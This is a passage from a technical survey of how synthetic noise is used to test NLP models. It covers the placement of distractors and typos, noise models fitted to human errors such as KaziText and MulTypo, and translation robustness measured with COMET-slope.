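In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) distinguished between the two explanations. They used a stronger model related to BiDAF and added enough paragraphs with distractors to make up 20% of the training data. The columns below give F1 scores for different positions of the test distractor.

| Distractors in training | Clean | End | Front | Random | Front, new fake answers |
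|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| At the end | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| At random, with varied fake answers | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The model trained on distractors at the end scored 27.6 points lower when the distractor was moved to the front, and another 5.1 points lower when the fake answers were changed, so position was the main cause of the failure. Compared with the model trained on random positions, it scored 2.6 points higher with the distractor at the end but 25 points lower with it at the front. A developer who tested only at the end would therefore have preferred the model trained on that position.

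The model without special training did almost equally badly wherever the noise was placed, so testing it at a single position would have given a fair picture of its weakness. Position mattered only when the model could learn to exploit it during training.

Wang and Bansal also trained models on distractors at other fixed positions. Training with the distractor at the front reversed the pattern, with scores of 79.81 when the test distractor was at the front and 60.22 when it was at the end. The corresponding scores were 72.79 and 75.47 after training with it as the third sentence, and 64.42 and 77.73 after training with it as the sixth. Wang and Bansal had predicted the direction of the third- and sixth-sentence results. A model that reads a paragraph in both directions can learn how often a distractor appears at each position, counted from either end. Many SQuAD paragraphs have only three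 to seven sentences, so the sixth position is usually close to the end, and the model learns to give less weight to sentences there. Random insertion leaves almost no such pattern, so it is a sensible choice for training data even when it imitates real documents poorly.

### Greetings, closings and repetitions

Some kinds of filler usually appear at particular points in a conversation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Dialogue Summarization Models*, Gupta, Gunasekara and colleagues (2023) added greetings at the start of conversations and closing remarks at the end. In between, they added requests to wait and requests to repeat something, the latter followed by a paraphrase of the earlier message. They used customer support exchanges from Twitter, staged conversations about bookings and similar tasks (TODSum), and the chats in SAMSum.

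The scores below measure how much the summaries changed, calculated as 100 × (1 − BERTScore) between the summaries with and without the added noise. Each score is an average over a PEGASUS, a BART and a T5 model trained on that dataset.

| Added text | Place | Customer support | TODSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Start | 20.01 | 6.61 | 32.89 |
| Closing remark | End | 9.80 | 2.02 | 16.29 |
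| Repetition | Inside | 18.04 | 5.96 | 27.32 |
| Request to wait | Inside | 14.15 | 4.31 | 22.19 |

Adding greetings changed the summaries at least twice as much as adding closing remarks in all three datasets. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to lead bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first. The first message in a support conversation often states the customer's problem, and an added greeting pushes that message out of first position.

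Two things weaken this explanation. First, a changed summary is not necessarily worse, and even the researchers' comparison with reference summaries uses the absolute difference, which counts an improvement as a loss of robustness. Second, greetings and closings differ in wording as well as position. "How may I help you today?" might disturb a summarizer more than "Thank you for contacting us" wherever it appears. To isolate the effect of position, the researchers would have had to put the same line in both places.

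Human ratings matched BERTScore in showing that greetings changed the summaries more than closings did, by 29.9 to 14.6 on the customer support data and 22.4 to 8.5 on SAMSum. They differed from BERTScore on requests to wait, which people judged the most disruptive addition, at 40.4 and 44.5. The contrast between start and end therefore seems fairly secure, but the order of the other additions depends on the measure.

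Noise changed the summaries much more for two models that had been trained to follow instructions but not on the customer support data. Additions to the conversation changed DIAL-BART0's summaries by 34.3 on average and FLAN-T5's by 44.1, compared with about 17 for the three models trained on that data. Noise at the end of the conversation also affected these two models more. Greetings changed FLAN-T5's summaries by 60.1 and closing remarks by 48.1, a much smaller ratio than for the three models trained on the customer support data.

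On the customer support data, repeating the message least relevant to the reference summary affected all three trained models more than repeating the most relevant one. The models apparently treated repeated messages as more important.

Gupta and colleagues based their additions on the Natural Conversation Framework, a catalogue of patterns drawn from thousands of real conversations. Annotators checked 480 of the altered conversations and found that the original reference summary was still valid for 97.5% of them. This is good evidence that the additions preserved the labels, but weaker evidence that they were realistic, because the annotators judged whether the summary still fitted and not whether the conversation sounded natural. The catalogue supports putting greetings first, but the researchers decided how many conversations would receive one.

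### How rarely random placement puts noise at the ends

Much of the stray text in web articles also has a usual place, with menus before the article and footers after it. An article of ten sentences has 11 gaps where a program can insert something: nine between sentences, one before the first and one after the last. Suppose the program inserts ten stray pieces, choosing a gap for each one independently and with equal probability. Each piece has a 2/11 chance of landing at one of the ends, so the chance that all ten do is

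$$\left(\frac{2}{11}\right)^{10} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 4 in 100 million. A tester would have to generate some 25 million noisy articles to expect a single one with the layout of an ordinary web page.

Random placement also interrupts the article far more than headers and footers, which never fall between its sentences. Each gap stays empty with probability (10/11)^10, or about 39%, so the ten pieces fall into five or six of the nine gaps between sentences on average. It is hard to say which layout is more harmful. Interruptions can separate a pronoun from its name, as Jia and Liang feared, but a long menu pushes the opening sentences away from the top, where a summarizer with lead bias gives the most weight.

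Putting all the noise at the start and end of an article would also be wrong, since photo credits and teasers for other stories often appear in the middle.

### Which letters and which words

The position of noise within a word also matters, and the usual choice is whether to leave the first and last letters in place. Belinkov and Bisk's French model did much worse when they shuffled all the letters than when they kept those two fixed, partly because only the full shuffle changed some short words.

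Keeping a word's first and last letters in place is a convention from research on reading, which found that people can still recognise words scrambled this way. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Word Form Matters*, which tested how language models recover the meaning of words such as "relatinioshp". When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the models' internal representation of a word ended up almost identical to that of the correct word, but when all of them were scrambled, the similarity reached only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is identical. The experiment cannot show how much the outer letters matter, because they never moved.

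Only half of the convention is realistic for imitating typists. *Domain specificity and data efficiency in typo tolerant spell checkers* (2023) found that, in searches on online marketplaces, letters are steadily more likely to be missing towards the end of a word. The typo program in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* uses a similar rule. It never changes the first letter, and it is twice as likely to change the last letter as the second. In a five-letter word, a third of the errors fall on the last letter. People judged its English typos natural in 10 of 15 sentences on average, compared with 4.8 for a simpler program. But the simpler program also ignored the keyboard layout, so the result does not show that the choice of position made the typos convincing.

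Errors late in a word may also be easier for models that read subwords. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, give the example of "robustnessd", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust", "ness" and "d", so the first two pieces are the same as in the correct word. An extra letter at the front would probably break up the first piece, so a program that is equally likely to alter any letter may exaggerate the harm done by ordinary typos.

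Which words receive the typos matters even more. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added typos to Google searches and measured answer recall at 5 for a dense retriever. They kept the typo probability the same but changed which words could receive typos. In the last row, only words that also occur in the passage with the answer, typically names, could receive them. The retriever in the last column was also trained with a contrastive objective, which teaches it to give a question and its misspelled versions similar vectors.

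| Words that can have typos | Trained on clean questions | Trained on typos | Typos and contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.31 | 66.45 | 67.47 |
| Any | 49.52 | 60.69 | 62.13 |
| All except function words | 40.60 | 56.14 | 57.78 |
| Words shared with the passage | 38.89 | 51.68 | 53.15 |

The retriever trained on clean questions lost 17.8 points when typos could fall anywhere and 28.4 when they fell on words shared with the passage. The remedies ranked in the same order in every row with typos, and training on typos gained between 11 and 16 points each time. Choosing carelessly which words to corrupt would therefore have given a wrong estimate of the loss, but it would not have changed which remedy ranked first.

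Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas traced much of the harm to rare words. They also found that deleting the misspelled word worked well when the word was unimportant, but was worse than leaving the typo in when the word was important. In "Where was president Lincoln born?", a retriever needs "Lincoln" but not "was".

A program that picks words with equal probability is as likely to choose "was" as "Lincoln". Longer words attract more typing errors, so the multilingual typo program weights each word by the square root of its length, which makes a ten-letter word 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as a three-letter one. Programs that search for the most damaging typos concentrate them much more heavily on certain words. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024), the chosen typos fell mostly on nouns, verbs and adjectives and rarely on function words. Ordinary typing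 errors probably reduce performance more than randomly placed typos do, but less than typos chosen for the damage they cause.

### Irrelevant text and current language models

The same sentence can do more harm in one place than in another. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added irrelevant sentences to multiple-choice questions about medical cases. One sentence mentions that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and "teardrop cells" is one of the wrong options. They tested each sentence at the end of the case description, in the middle and at the start. These are some of the accuracies for sentences that use a medical term as a joke or metaphor:

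| Model | No distractor | End | Middle | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| Phi-4 | 70.9 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 77.5 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 67.5 |

All nine models tested did worst with the distractor at the end, by 4.1 to 10.5 points. Their accuracy ranking was nearly the same at every position, with only neighbouring models swapping places. Their losses were less consistent across positions. Phi-4 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B both lost 19.2 points with the distractor at the end, but with it at the start Phi-4 lost 13.6 and Qwen lost 10.0.

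Distractors may do more harm at the end because the question follows immediately. Wang and Bansal's untrained model, which showed no such effect, received the question separately from the paragraph. The way Hong and colleagues selected distractors may also contribute. They had a language model write up to eight candidates for each wrong option and kept the one that misled a reference model most. If the reference model saw the candidates at the end of the case, the selection favoured sentences that mislead well in that position. As in Jia and Liang's test, the losses are much larger than accidental remarks would cause.

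Hong and colleagues also found that the measured benefit of a remedy can depend on where the distractor is placed. One crude remedy prevents the model from using the last sentence of the case, whatever it contains. When the distractor was at the end, this raised accuracy by 18.6 to 30.9 points, more than their own method did in all six comparisons. When the distractor was in the middle or at the start, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 to 9.1 points, while their method, which searches for the distractor, still raised it by 6.8 to 16.4 points.

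*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the largest drop in performance when unrelated chat history followed the question, because models tend to answer the last message they receive. Long irrelevant documents before the question also lowered performance, apparently because the model lost track of the question while reading them. The researchers recommend putting the question last.

The amount of irrelevant text also affects accuracy. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small language model was less accurate when it received irrelevant passages along with the passage containing the answer than when it received the answer passage alone. This was true whether the answer passage was far from the question, near it or in between. With the answer passage farthest away, accuracy fell from 0.447 with one irrelevant passage to 0.378 with four. A test of position should therefore keep the amount of noise constant.

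### A test that varies position

The simplest design puts the same stray pieces into the same documents at the start, in the middle and at the end, and reports a separate loss for each position. Anyone who knows how often noise occurs in each place can then combine the losses with the weighted sum used earlier for types of noise. Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.5 points at the end, 14.7 in the middle and 14.3 at the start. If 20% of real distractors came at the end, 50% in the middle and 30% at the start, the expected loss would be

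$$0.2 \times 22.5 + 0.5 \times 14.7 + 0.3 \times 14.3 \approx 16.1,$$

well below the 22.5 points that a test at the end alone would report.

Someone can estimate these shares by marking where the stray text is in a few real documents, without reference summaries or answers. With one stray piece in each of 50 documents, a share is uncertain by at most about 14 percentage points either way. In this example, moving 14 points from the middle to the end raises the expected loss by only 1.1 points.

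A list of misspelled searches and their corrections can show where typing errors tend to occur. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) found the first character at which each pair differs, divided its position by the length of the search, and placed synthetic typos according to the resulting distribution.

When documents contain several stray pieces, the tester should copy the whole layout of a real document, such as four pieces before the article, one in the middle and five after it. Drawing each position separately ignores how the positions are related. If 80% of stray pieces are at the ends, independent draws for articles with ten pieces each put all ten at the ends in only 11% of articles, even if most real pages have that layout. In question answering, the tester should also record how close the noise is to the answer, because edits to the sentence containing the answer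 do the most harm.

If a remedy involves training on noisy text, the test should place noise in at least one position that never had noise in training. The Wang and Bansal model that was trained with distractors at the end of the input would have failed this check by more than 27 points.

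## Noise models fitted to human errors

From a collection of human errors, researchers can estimate such things as where typing errors occur and how often each type occurs. They can turn the counts for each type into probabilities and have a program sample new errors from them. Belinkov and Bisk instead sampled uniformly from lists of human misspellings, which discarded the frequency of each error. A fitted noise model preserves the frequencies and generates new errors, so it can add noise to any clean text.

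In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) built KaziText, a noise model fitted to human errors in Czech, English, German and Russian. They used it to test models on five kinds of language task, and could check some of the results on sentences written by real users.

### From corrections to probabilities

KaziText starts from grammatical-error-correction corpora, which are collections of sentences in which annotators have marked and corrected the mistakes. Each correction records the error's position, its type and the correct text. Reversing the corrections shows how people turn correct text into incorrect text. For example, if an annotator changed "take" to "takes", the writer had left off the ending.

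The program recognises eight types of error:

- missing diacritics (accent marks), either on single letters or throughout a sentence
- wrong capital or small letters
- spelling errors, including real words used by mistake ("brake" for "break")
- wrong prefixes and suffixes ("doing" for "do")
- wrong punctuation
- missing or extra spaces
- neighbouring words in the wrong order
- other common substitutions ("a" for "the")

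KaziText estimates the probability of each error by counting how often it occurs. It also measures how much the error rate varies from sentence to sentence. The figures for one group of writers make up a profile. The Czech profiles, for example, describe schoolchildren, people in web discussions, second-language learners, and young Romani speakers.

The program scales the probabilities to reach a chosen noise rate. Suppose a tester takes the profile of English learners, who made errors in 11.3% of tokens, and asks for an average error rate of 20%. The scaling factor is 20/11.3, or about 1.77. The program first draws a separate error rate for each sentence. If it draws 17% for "My brother often takes the train to work in Prague", scaling raises this to 30%, and about three of the ten words should change. A wrong ending, a wrong article and a missing capital would give "My brother often take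 a train to work in prague".

A tester can also switch error types on or off. The first four types never change the number of words, so Náplava and colleagues used only those in tests with a correct label for every word. With the other four off, the article in the example would stay unchanged, leaving two errors.

Estimating errors from human writing does not guarantee label preservation. One of the paper's examples of a prefix error turns "bid" into "forbid".

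### Which tasks and languages suffered

Scores fell roughly linearly as the share of altered tokens rose to 30%. The slopes were similar for different groups of writers, although the groups make different kinds of error. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of types. In NoiseQA, too, random typos and a synthetic voice lowered BERT's score by about the same amount per point of word error. If Náplava and colleagues are right, the error rate is the most useful thing to take from a corpus of human errors. In the Czech test profiles, this rate ranged from 6.4% of tokens for schoolchildren to 27.1% for learners.

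Their own results contain exceptions, however. Lowercasing the whole text reduced the F1 score for finding names from 82.65 to 73.61 in German, but by more than 30 points in English and Czech. German capitalises every noun, so capital letters are weak evidence that a word is a name. Removing all diacritics from Czech web discussions lowered the translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points. The profiles may have similar effects because each mixes many types of error whose differences partly average out, which would not happen in a test with a single type.

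Tasks also differed in sensitivity. On text with Czech learners' errors, a program that finds each word's dictionary form made 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text, and one that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on made 8 times as many. The first task is harder because the program must output every letter correctly, whereas a program can often recognise a noun without identifying the exact word. Punctuation errors consistently harmed translation and reading comprehension.

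In these comparisons, the researchers added one error type after another, each at its natural frequency. A large drop in performance at one step can therefore mean that the newly added errors are especially harmful or just that they are common.

### A check on real Czech sentences

For translation, Náplava and colleagues collected 2,223 noisy Czech sentences from users of reverso.net, each with a hand-corrected version and an English translation. Peters and Martins later described this triple as the ideal test item. The table gives BLEU scores for a Czech-English system, the same system trained on a mixture of clean and KaziText-altered sentences, and the original system with a separate program correcting its input.

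| System | Original noisy sentences | Hand-corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with fitted noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The users' errors lowered the untreated system's score by 7.6 points. Training with noise recovered about half of this loss, and automatic correction recovered about a tenth. Training with noise had also done better than automatic correction on synthetic learner errors, so for translation the ranking carried over to natural noise.

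On synthetic errors in grammatical analysis and named entity recognition, correcting the text first worked better than training the model on noisy text. Náplava and colleagues had expected this because those tasks have little training data, and a model might struggle to learn the task and the errors together. They had no natural noise for these tasks, so it is not known whether the same ranking holds on real human errors.

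The gain of 3.7 points contrasts with the mixed results that Karpukhin and colleagues obtained on Reddit posts. One likely reason is that the Czech errors reduced performance much more, which left more to recover. It is less clear whether fitting the noise to human errors helped, because Náplava and colleagues did not compare their system with one trained on arbitrary edits at the same rate.

They also did not use the sentences to check the size of the robustness drop. A tester could easily do this by adding KaziText errors to the hand-corrected sentences at the rate found in the originals and seeing whether the score falls from 50.9 to about 43.3.

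### What a fitted model assumes

Anyone who tests with a fitted noise model assumes that the writers in its source corpus resemble the users of the system being tested. Most of the KaziText corpora consist of essays by learners or students, who may make different errors from people typing into a website. Two other studies suggest that a fitted model loses much of its advantage on text from other sources.

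*Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* compared spelling correctors trained on synthetic typos fitted to search logs with ones trained on uniformly random typos. On typos from the same search logs, fitting raised the share of correct repairs from 43.70% to 56.84%. On three other collections of English misspellings, fitting raised it by only 2.3 to 4.1 points. The first test also gave fitting an advantage, because it used the same 195,000 typos from which the researchers had calculated the statistics for their synthetic noise.

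Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, studied errors made by optical character recognition (OCR), the software that reads text from images. They turned clean sentences into distorted images, read them with version 4 of the OCR program Tesseract, and fitted two noise models to the errors. One used a table of edit probabilities for each letter, and the other was a neural network trained to turn clean text into noisy text. These are F1 scores for finding names after training with each kind of noise:

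| Training noise | Tesseract 4 errors | Tesseract 3 errors | Transplanted human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.71 | 80.48 | 88.79 |
| All edit types equally likely | 88.01 | 85.59 | 90.77 |
| Fitted table of edits | 88.62 | 85.29 | 90.82 |
| Fitted neural network | 89.39 | 85.38 | 90.92 |

Arbitrary edits produced most of the gain in every case. The better fitted model added 1.4 points on errors from the Tesseract version it had learned from, but almost nothing on human misspellings. On errors from the older Tesseract version, both fitted models did slightly worse than arbitrary edits.

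Many generators also assume that errors are independent. Namysl and colleagues tested this by comparing error rates across sentences. The OCR program transcribed some sentences perfectly and made others almost illegible, while the table of edits, whether or not it was fitted, gave most sentences a similar number of errors. Some of this clustering may have occurred because the experiment varied the fonts and distortions between images.

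Two texts with the same average error rate can have very different shares of error-free sentences. If each word independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 35% of ten-word sentences contain no error. If half the words are wrong in one sentence out of five and the other sentences have no errors, the average error rate is still 10%, but 80% of sentences contain no error. The average loss is the same for both texts if every error does equal harm. If the loss grows faster than the number of errors, as Jung and Choi found for one model, the average loss is higher for the text with clustered errors.

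KaziText deals with part of this problem by drawing a separate error rate for each sentence. Errors within a word can also be connected. *KeySense* (2026) found that when typists rest all ten fingers on a touchscreen, a resting finger near the intended one can also register, which produces bursts of several wrong letters. A model based only on the distance between keys would miss these bursts.

The third assumption is that the mix of error types stays the same when the error rate changes. None of these studies tested this directly, and there are reasons to doubt it. Czech schoolchildren make few errors, while learners make many and of different kinds, so multiplying the children's errors by four does not produce learners' text. Some habits are also all or nothing. A person who types Czech without diacritics omits all of them, and doubling the rate of occasional omissions does not imitate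 this. A tester could check the assumption by sorting a corpus's sentences by error rate and comparing the mix of error types in the cleanest and noisiest groups.

### Typing errors from keyboard layouts

A corpus of corrected errors does not exist for every language. MulTypo, the program introduced in October 2025 in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, relies instead on keyboard layouts and published findings about typing. It covers twelve languages. The tester chooses the number of typos as a percentage of the number of words, and the program adds them one at a time:

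1. It picks a word, favouring long ones and skipping numbers, whether written as digits or words.
2. It picks a letter, never the first and more often one near the end.
3. It deletes the letter, replaces it or swaps it with its neighbour, with a probability of 28.25% each, or inserts an extra letter, with a probability of 15.25%.
4. It checks that the edit has really changed the word, and halves that word's chance of being picked again.

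The noise model replaces a letter with one from the key immediately to its left or right. It swaps two letters only if they are typed by different hands, since such errors often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It leaves numbers unchanged, which keeps the labels correct but makes arithmetic problems easier than they would be with real typing errors.

MulTypo's mix of operations draws on *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* (Baba and Suzuki, 2012), a keystroke study which found that the errors people fix while typing differ clearly in type from those they leave in the text. Only the errors left in the text reach a language model, and MulTypo's developers do not specify which group their proportions describe. In the search logs used for the spelling corrector, 33% of typos were insertions and 11% were swaps, roughly the reverse of MulTypo's proportions.

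The downloadable version, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, differs slightly from the published rules in also using the keys above and below. In its sample output, a requested rate of 25% produced four misspelled words out of ten. Rounding up within each five-word sentence would explain this. Testers who use short inputs should count the errors in the output.

The developers tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters, at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and translation. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest instruction-tuned models lost between 5.7% and 9.9% of their average score, and the largest lost between 3.7% and 5.7%. Scores fell much more in mathematics than in judging pairs of sentences. Qwen's mathematics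 accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

The effect also varied by language. At 10%, Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but gained 2.0% in English. The developers conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages, though Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Differences between languages may also partly reflect the tasks, which were not the same for every language. The Greek average, for example, does not include mathematics.

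Only MulTypo's 10% setting is close to the error rate of the retyped questions in NoiseQA, but later studies have used MulTypo at high rates.

### Looking natural and doing the same harm

To test whether MulTypo's typos were realistic, its developers asked at least 15 people per language to judge 15 sentences altered by MulTypo and 15 altered by a simpler program that ignores keyboard layout. The judges called MulTypo's sentences natural significantly more often in 11 of the 12 languages. The exception was Arabic, where they judged an average of 6.00 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 6.60 of the 15 from the simpler program.

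The judges' instructions may have helped MulTypo, because they gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural ones, and the simpler program lacks that feature. The judges also saw no sentences with real typing errors, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. English speakers accepted 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences on average, but they might not have accepted all 15 from a human typist. A third of the sentences also had typos at the 70% rate. For Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges were not fluent speakers.

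The developers then gave the same task to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten times per sentence. The caption describes the results as the average number of times out of ten that Gemini judged a sentence natural, but ten of the twelve averages for MulTypo are above 10, and the highest is 13.5. The unit is probably sentences out of 15, as in the human study. If so, Gemini judged 90% of the English sentences natural, while people judged only 67% natural. Gemini judged MulTypo's sentences natural more often than the simpler program's in every language, though the difference was not significant in Arabic. Repeated answers from one model are much weaker evidence than answers from ten different people.

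In a third experiment, the developers measured the effect on performance by comparing both programs with transplanted errors, using the Wikipedia misspellings collected by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The scores below are averages over up to four languages for one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

| Task | Typo rate | Simpler program | MulTypo | Wikipedia misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
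| Mathematics | 10% | 46.90 | 53.80 | 53.30 |
| Mathematics | 70% | 12.00 | 38.80 | 16.40 |
| Reading comprehension | 10% | 74.83 | 76.58 | 73.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 70% | 56.20 | 61.85 | 52.65 |
| Translation | 10% | 35.47 | 35.35 | 35.20 |
| Translation | 70% | 24.21 | 29.68 | 22.47 |

In the developers' full results, MulTypo falls between the simpler program and the Wikipedia misspellings in only 2 of 15 comparisons, though they write that it generally does and take this as support for its realism. The simpler program came closer to the Wikipedia misspellings than MulTypo did in 11 of the 15, and MulTypo was milder than the misspellings in 13.

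The program that people found more natural was usually the worse predictor of the loss caused by human misspellings. This does not prove that the simpler program is the better model of typing, because the results come from a single model and transplanted errors are an imperfect standard. The Wikipedia list includes some words with a different meaning and, as Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues note, few misspelled names.

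Noise can easily meet one of the two criteria without meeting the other, because a judge considers whether a finger could have slipped that way, while the loss depends mostly on how many errors there are and which words they fall on.

A noise model can also be judged by how closely its error statistics match those of human errors. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) adjusted synthetic errors until the distances between correct and misspelled words resembled those on Twitter. The two distributions differed by 0.14 on a measure where zero means identical. This is a good match in how badly words are misspelled, but it doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same words or do the same harm.

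### Variation without mistakes

People also vary their wording without making mistakes, and a model of spelling errors leaves this variation out. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, studied rewordings that do not change the translation into a given language. In French, "Moi je vais à la bibliothèque" puts more emphasis on the speaker than "Je vais à la bibliothèque", but both translate into English as "I'm going to the library". Spanish can express the emphasis with "yo", so the pair does not qualify for translation into Spanish.

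Small rewordings can cause large errors. M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, correctly translated a Portuguese request beginning with "por favor" ("please"). When the request began with the less common synonym "por obséquio", the model produced "For obsession, don't wake her up now."

Bremerman and colleagues used data from the language-learning company Duolingo, in which each English sentence has about 300 accepted translations by learners on average. They reversed the direction, so that hundreds of foreign sentences shared one English translation, and fine-tuned M2M-100 on different selections of these sentences. For the synthetic version, they took the most common wording and had a program alter it nine times. The program changed letters and capitals at random in Hungarian and Portuguese, but in Japanese it followed rules that imitate real rewordings, such as replacing one word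 for "I" with another. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English, tested on all the human wordings.

| Further training | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Most common wording only | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Most common wording and nine synthetic variants | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Ten human wordings | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Bremerman and colleagues conclude that synthetic variants provide some of the benefit of human ones, especially in Japanese. Training on synthetic variants did give better scores than no further training, but training on the most common wording alone gave almost the same scores. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from training on sentences like Duolingo's. The synthetic variants themselves added 1.6 points in Portuguese and nothing in the other two languages.

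Which of the two remedies worked better also depended on the test. When Bremerman and colleagues altered the test sentences with the same programs, the models trained on synthetic variants generally did better than those trained on human wordings. A developer with only the synthetic test would have chosen the training that helped far less with the way people phrase things. But the models trained on human wordings scored below the original M2M-100 on Japanese Reddit posts, which differ from Duolingo's sentences in topic and style as well as in noise.

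## Artificial errors and social media text in newer translation models

Most of the translation models in the earlier sections handled a single pair of languages, and their failures persuaded many researchers that misspellings easily break translation. In March 2024, Peters and Martins asked whether this was still true of large multilingual models and language models. They tested four systems on synthetic typos and then on social media text, so their results can be used to check how well the first test predicts the second.

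OPUS is a family of small models, each trained on one pair of languages. The English-to-French model has 233 million parameters. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted to translation, and GPT-3.5 is an OpenAI model of undisclosed size. Newer models have replaced all four, but the comparison is still useful because the four translate clean text almost equally well.

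### How COMET-slope works

The test sentences came from FLORES-200, a collection of clean sentences with human translations. A program added a typing error to between 10% and 100% of the words. Each test used only one type of error: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the language's keyboard layout.

Peters and Martins then summarised each model's decline in a single number. If *C(p)* is the COMET score when a share *p* of the words contains an error, they fitted the line

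$$C(p) - C(0) \approx \beta p$$

and called *β* the COMET-slope. The line has no intercept because the loss at *p* = 0 is zero by definition. A slope of −20 means that the model would lose about 20 COMET points if every word contained an error.

The usual least-squares solution for such a line is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,[C(p_i) - C(0)]}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

which is an average of the loss per unit of noise, with each noise level weighted by *p²*. If there are ten evenly spaced levels, the measurement at 10% has about 0.3% of the weight, and the measurements at 50% and above have 92%. The slope therefore describes heavily corrupted text and contains almost no information about text with a few typos.

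Peters and Martins always gave COMET the clean source, which keeps typos in the source from distorting the scores. With the noisy source, a score could fall because COMET handled the typos badly, or stay high because a misspelled word copied into the translation matched the source. The clean source also reflects what the writer meant, which is what a reader of the translation wants to know.

These are the results for English to French:

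| Model | Clean score | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, deleted letter | Slope, doubled letter | Slope, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

The scores on clean text are within 1.1 points of each other, but swapping letters lowered OPUS's score sixteen times as much as GPT-3.5's. None of the three open systems used any technique designed to make it robust.

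Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference. Swapped letters hurt M2M-100, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly as much as they hurt OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB behaved much like the full one. Peters and Martins leave the cause open, but they found that typos break words into more pieces for OPUS than for the other models. The OPUS English tokenizer used 1.25 pieces per clean word and 2.71 when every word had a neighbouring-key error, compared with 1.24 and 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

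Failures in robust models can also be harder to notice. When translating from French, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the French input contained more errors, so a reader could not have told from the style that the translation was getting worse.

### What the slopes predict for Reddit posts

Real text contains far fewer typos than these tests. In MTNT, the collection of translated Reddit posts, only about 2.18% of the English words are misspelled. Multiplying that rate by the slope for swapped letters gives a rough prediction of the loss. For OPUS it is

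$$0.0218 \times 71.02 \approx 1.5$$

The misspellings lower COMET by about 0.5 points for NLLB, 0.4 for Tower and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. The models keep their order, but the gap between the first and the last shrinks from 67 points to about 1.5. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) use the rule of thumb that a COMET difference is meaningful only if it exceeds 0.5. By that rule, the misspellings would make only OPUS noticeably worse.

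The calculation assumes that the loss grows in a straight line from zero, although the lowest rate tested was 10% and the result at that rate barely affects the fit. The true losses are smaller if a model can guess an isolated misspelled word from the intact words around it, and larger if the score falls quickly at first and then levels off because the translation is already ruined. The calculation also assumes that a real misspelling does as much harm as a swapped pair of letters, and that it falls on the same sorts of words in sentences of similar difficulty. Replacing swaps with another typing error changes the predictions little, with OPUS losing 1.0 to 1.6 points and GPT-3.5 less than 0.2.

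The 2.18% figure also leaves out most of the difficulties in MTNT, because misspellings are only one of them. The *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), a report on a competition that used the collection, gives examples that include the misspelling "recieve", but also "wanna", "there are less people" and "This is so kawaii", which mixes English with Japanese.

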